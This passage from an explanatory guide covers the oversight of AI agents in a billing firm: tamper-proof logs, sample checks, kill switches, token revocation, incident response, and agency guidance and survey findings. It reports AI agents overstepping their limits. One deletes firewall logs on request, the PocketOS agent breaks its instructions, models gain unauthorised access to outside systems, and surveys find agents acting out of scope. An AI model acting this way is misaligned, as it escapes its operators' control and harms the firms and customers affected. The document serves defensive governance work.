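The systems and the gateway should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to alter them. The six agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and they want a person to review any request to delete entries.

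A log that copies every email in full becomes another store of sensitive data. OpenAI suggests logging references and details of decisions, with as little of the content itself as possible. A firm that does this has to keep each original email for as long as it keeps the log, or the reference will point to an email that no longer exists.

One application's audit log is much easier to use than logs from several. The customer-records system already records who opened each case, in one format and by one clock. For the embedded assistant, the firm mainly needs to mark which searches the assistant ran and which the representative ran. The dispute agent leaves entries in four logs, which may follow different clocks. If the billing system's clock runs three minutes slow, the credit will appear to come before the agent opened the policy. The four systems may also keep their logs for different periods.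 If the email system deletes its log after 90 days, the firm can't fully reconstruct a dispute that a customer reopens after four months.

### Checking a sample

Once the agent works within limits, people check only some of its disputes. Suppose they check 5% of the 50 daily cases and 2% of cases contain an error (illustrative figures):

errors found per day: 50 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.05, or one in 20 working days

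On average, the agent will have made about 20 errors, or 2% of a month's 1,000 disputes, by the time the firm finds one. The sample contains 50 cases over those 20 days, and the chance that none has an error is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

With a higher error rate, the firm would find an error sooner, but the agent would have made the same number of errors by then. If a faulty update raised the rate to 20%, the firm would find an error after about two days, and the agent would again have made about 20. That number depends only on the share of cases that people check, so checking 20% of cases would reduce it to about five.

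Since billing already compares every credit with its invoice, people can sample more heavily from large credits and from the first days after a change. An alarm for unusually many credits in a day also helps. If 20 of the 50 daily disputes normally earn a credit, an alarm set at 31 credits would go off by chance only about once in three years. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks, because customers report a missing credit much more often than an undeserved one.

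### Why stopping and revoking are separate

Stopping the agent affects the harness and revoking its access affects the other systems, so either step alone can leave something running, as in the firm's revocation tests.

| What the firm does | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the harness | New decisions and tool calls | Queued emails, and any copy of a token that is still valid |
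| Revokes the tokens | Access, once each system learns of it | The harness, which may request new tokens, and jobs that a system has already accepted |
| Closes the gateway to the agent | All calls that go through the gateway | Queued emails, and tokens that someone uses elsewhere |

A system that checks tokens without contacting the authorisation server may accept a revoked token until it expires. Short-lived tokens therefore also help in an emergency, because they limit how long an agent can keep using a revoked token.

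*Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* (Woollacott) reports a survey in which 49% of organisations said they disable identities or revoke tokens to control agents, and 42% said they shut down the computing environment where an agent runs. The figures don't show how many do both.

The gateway is the best emergency switch for the dispute agent because one action there cuts off its access to all four systems. Staff should then stop the harness, revoke the tokens and clear the queues. They also need a list of unfinished disputes, since a stop at 14:07 could leave a customer with a credit and no letter.

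If the embedded assistant works in the representative's session, it has no separate access to revoke. An administrator stops it by switching the feature off, and the representative continues writing replies herself.

### Stop, contain, recover and learn

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into these four steps. Suppose an overnight update to the billing connector removes the label that marks cancelled invoices. Customers who received a corrected invoice write in because they think the firm has charged them twice, and the agent now agrees with them. It has credited eight of them by 11:00, when a representative notices the mistake.

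1. **Stop.** Staff pause the agent, withdraw its permission to post credits and send new disputes to representatives.
2. **Contain.** They restore the old connector, hold the eight credits, which are still pending, and look for other programs that use the connector.
3. **Recover.** They use the log to find every dispute the agent has handled since the update, including any that nobody has questioned. They cancel the wrong credits and write to the customers, who already have letters promising money.
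4. **Learn.** They add the eight disputes to the test set and require future connector updates to pass it. The agent restarts at the approval stage.

People should make the repairs. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied automated incident response, says an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make matters worse. Here, an agent that still treated the cancelled invoices as real might post the credits again. OpenAI would let software contain an incident automatically, but only through limited actions that people have approved beforehand.

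OpenAI also advises firms to hold drills before they give an agent broad autonomy, including one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data. Firms should write down who responds, how to stop the agent, and what has to happen before it can resume.

### Treating the model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues for planning on the assumption that such failures will happen. He proposes treating every advanced model as a possible insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems. Even without malice, any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

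Nadella points out that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. A second model can check the first, but nobody fully understands the second model either. He therefore wants firms to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Controls on access and actions should sit outside the model, every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record, and an authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task. When something goes wrong, the firm should tell the people affected and share what it learned.

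Microsoft's argument is sound, although the company sells security and identity software and would profit if firms took its advice. The PocketOS deletion supports the argument, because the agent broke its written instructions and nothing outside the model stopped it. TechTarget also reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents, one of them undetected for months, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

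The six agencies caution that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. An employee may hold back for fear of losing a job, and few employees could post a bad credit in every open dispute within minutes, the way an agent could. Nadella also wants firms to be able to reproduce how an outcome came about. But the agencies note that an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice, so in practice investigators will have to rely on the log rather than rerun the task.

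The host application already provides most of the outside control for the embedded assistant. The idea matters more for the dispute agent, because the firm has to build that control itself.

### Official guidance

The guidance from the six agencies is advice, not law, but parts of it are specific enough to check:

| What the agencies advise | What it means for the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Hard to meet, because account histories are sensitive |
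| Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide what needs approval | The $200 limit belongs in billing |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Deleting an important record would always need a person |
| Make the agent stop and refer uncertain cases | An invoice it can't match goes to a representative |
| Test the procedures for responding to an incident | Staff practise stopping the agent before launch |

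Taken literally, the first item would rule out most agents that work with customer records. The billing firm can reduce the risk by limiting the agent to one account at a time, but payment histories are still sensitive. If the firm goes ahead, it should record who accepted that risk and why. The agencies distinguish agents from AI that produces content for people to use, so an assistant that only drafts replies is largely outside their guidance.

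The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants firms to establish before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent that the firm can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice asks firms to make each action attributable to a system or user and to keep an emergency shutdown.

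### How firms do in practice

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many firms can't yet do this. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research company, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, their organisations are in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, have at least 1,000 employees, and are all deploying or evaluating agents.

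Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope. According to TechInformed, the wording covered an agent acting "outside its intended scope or authorized access". The 65% combines 29% who reported measurable impact, such as exposed data or disruption, with 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. Because the figure counts organisations rather than tasks, a firm with one incident in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one every day.

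The answers about responding to incidents are more worrying. Mascellino reports that only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. For the dispute agent, that record would cover 1,000 disputes and about 6,000 operations.

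Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. A firm that stopped approving password resets but still approves every payment could answer yes, so the share that has dropped approval altogether may be smaller. In the same survey, 84% claim to see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes.

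*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies in another survey hesitate to let AI act without human approval. A company could easily be in both this group and the 70%.

Differences in wording also make the incident figures hard to compare. In Illumio's ten-market survey, 24% of respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). EMA's figure is much higher, at 65%, but it includes near misses and a wider range of behaviour. Both sponsors sell products that address the problems they report, and neither survey gives a failure rate per task.

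EMA also found that organisations had paused or dropped about 30% of their agent pilots, many of which still had working credentials. If the billing firm retires the dispute agent, it should revoke the agent's access in all four systems and close its account, as it would for an employee who leaves.
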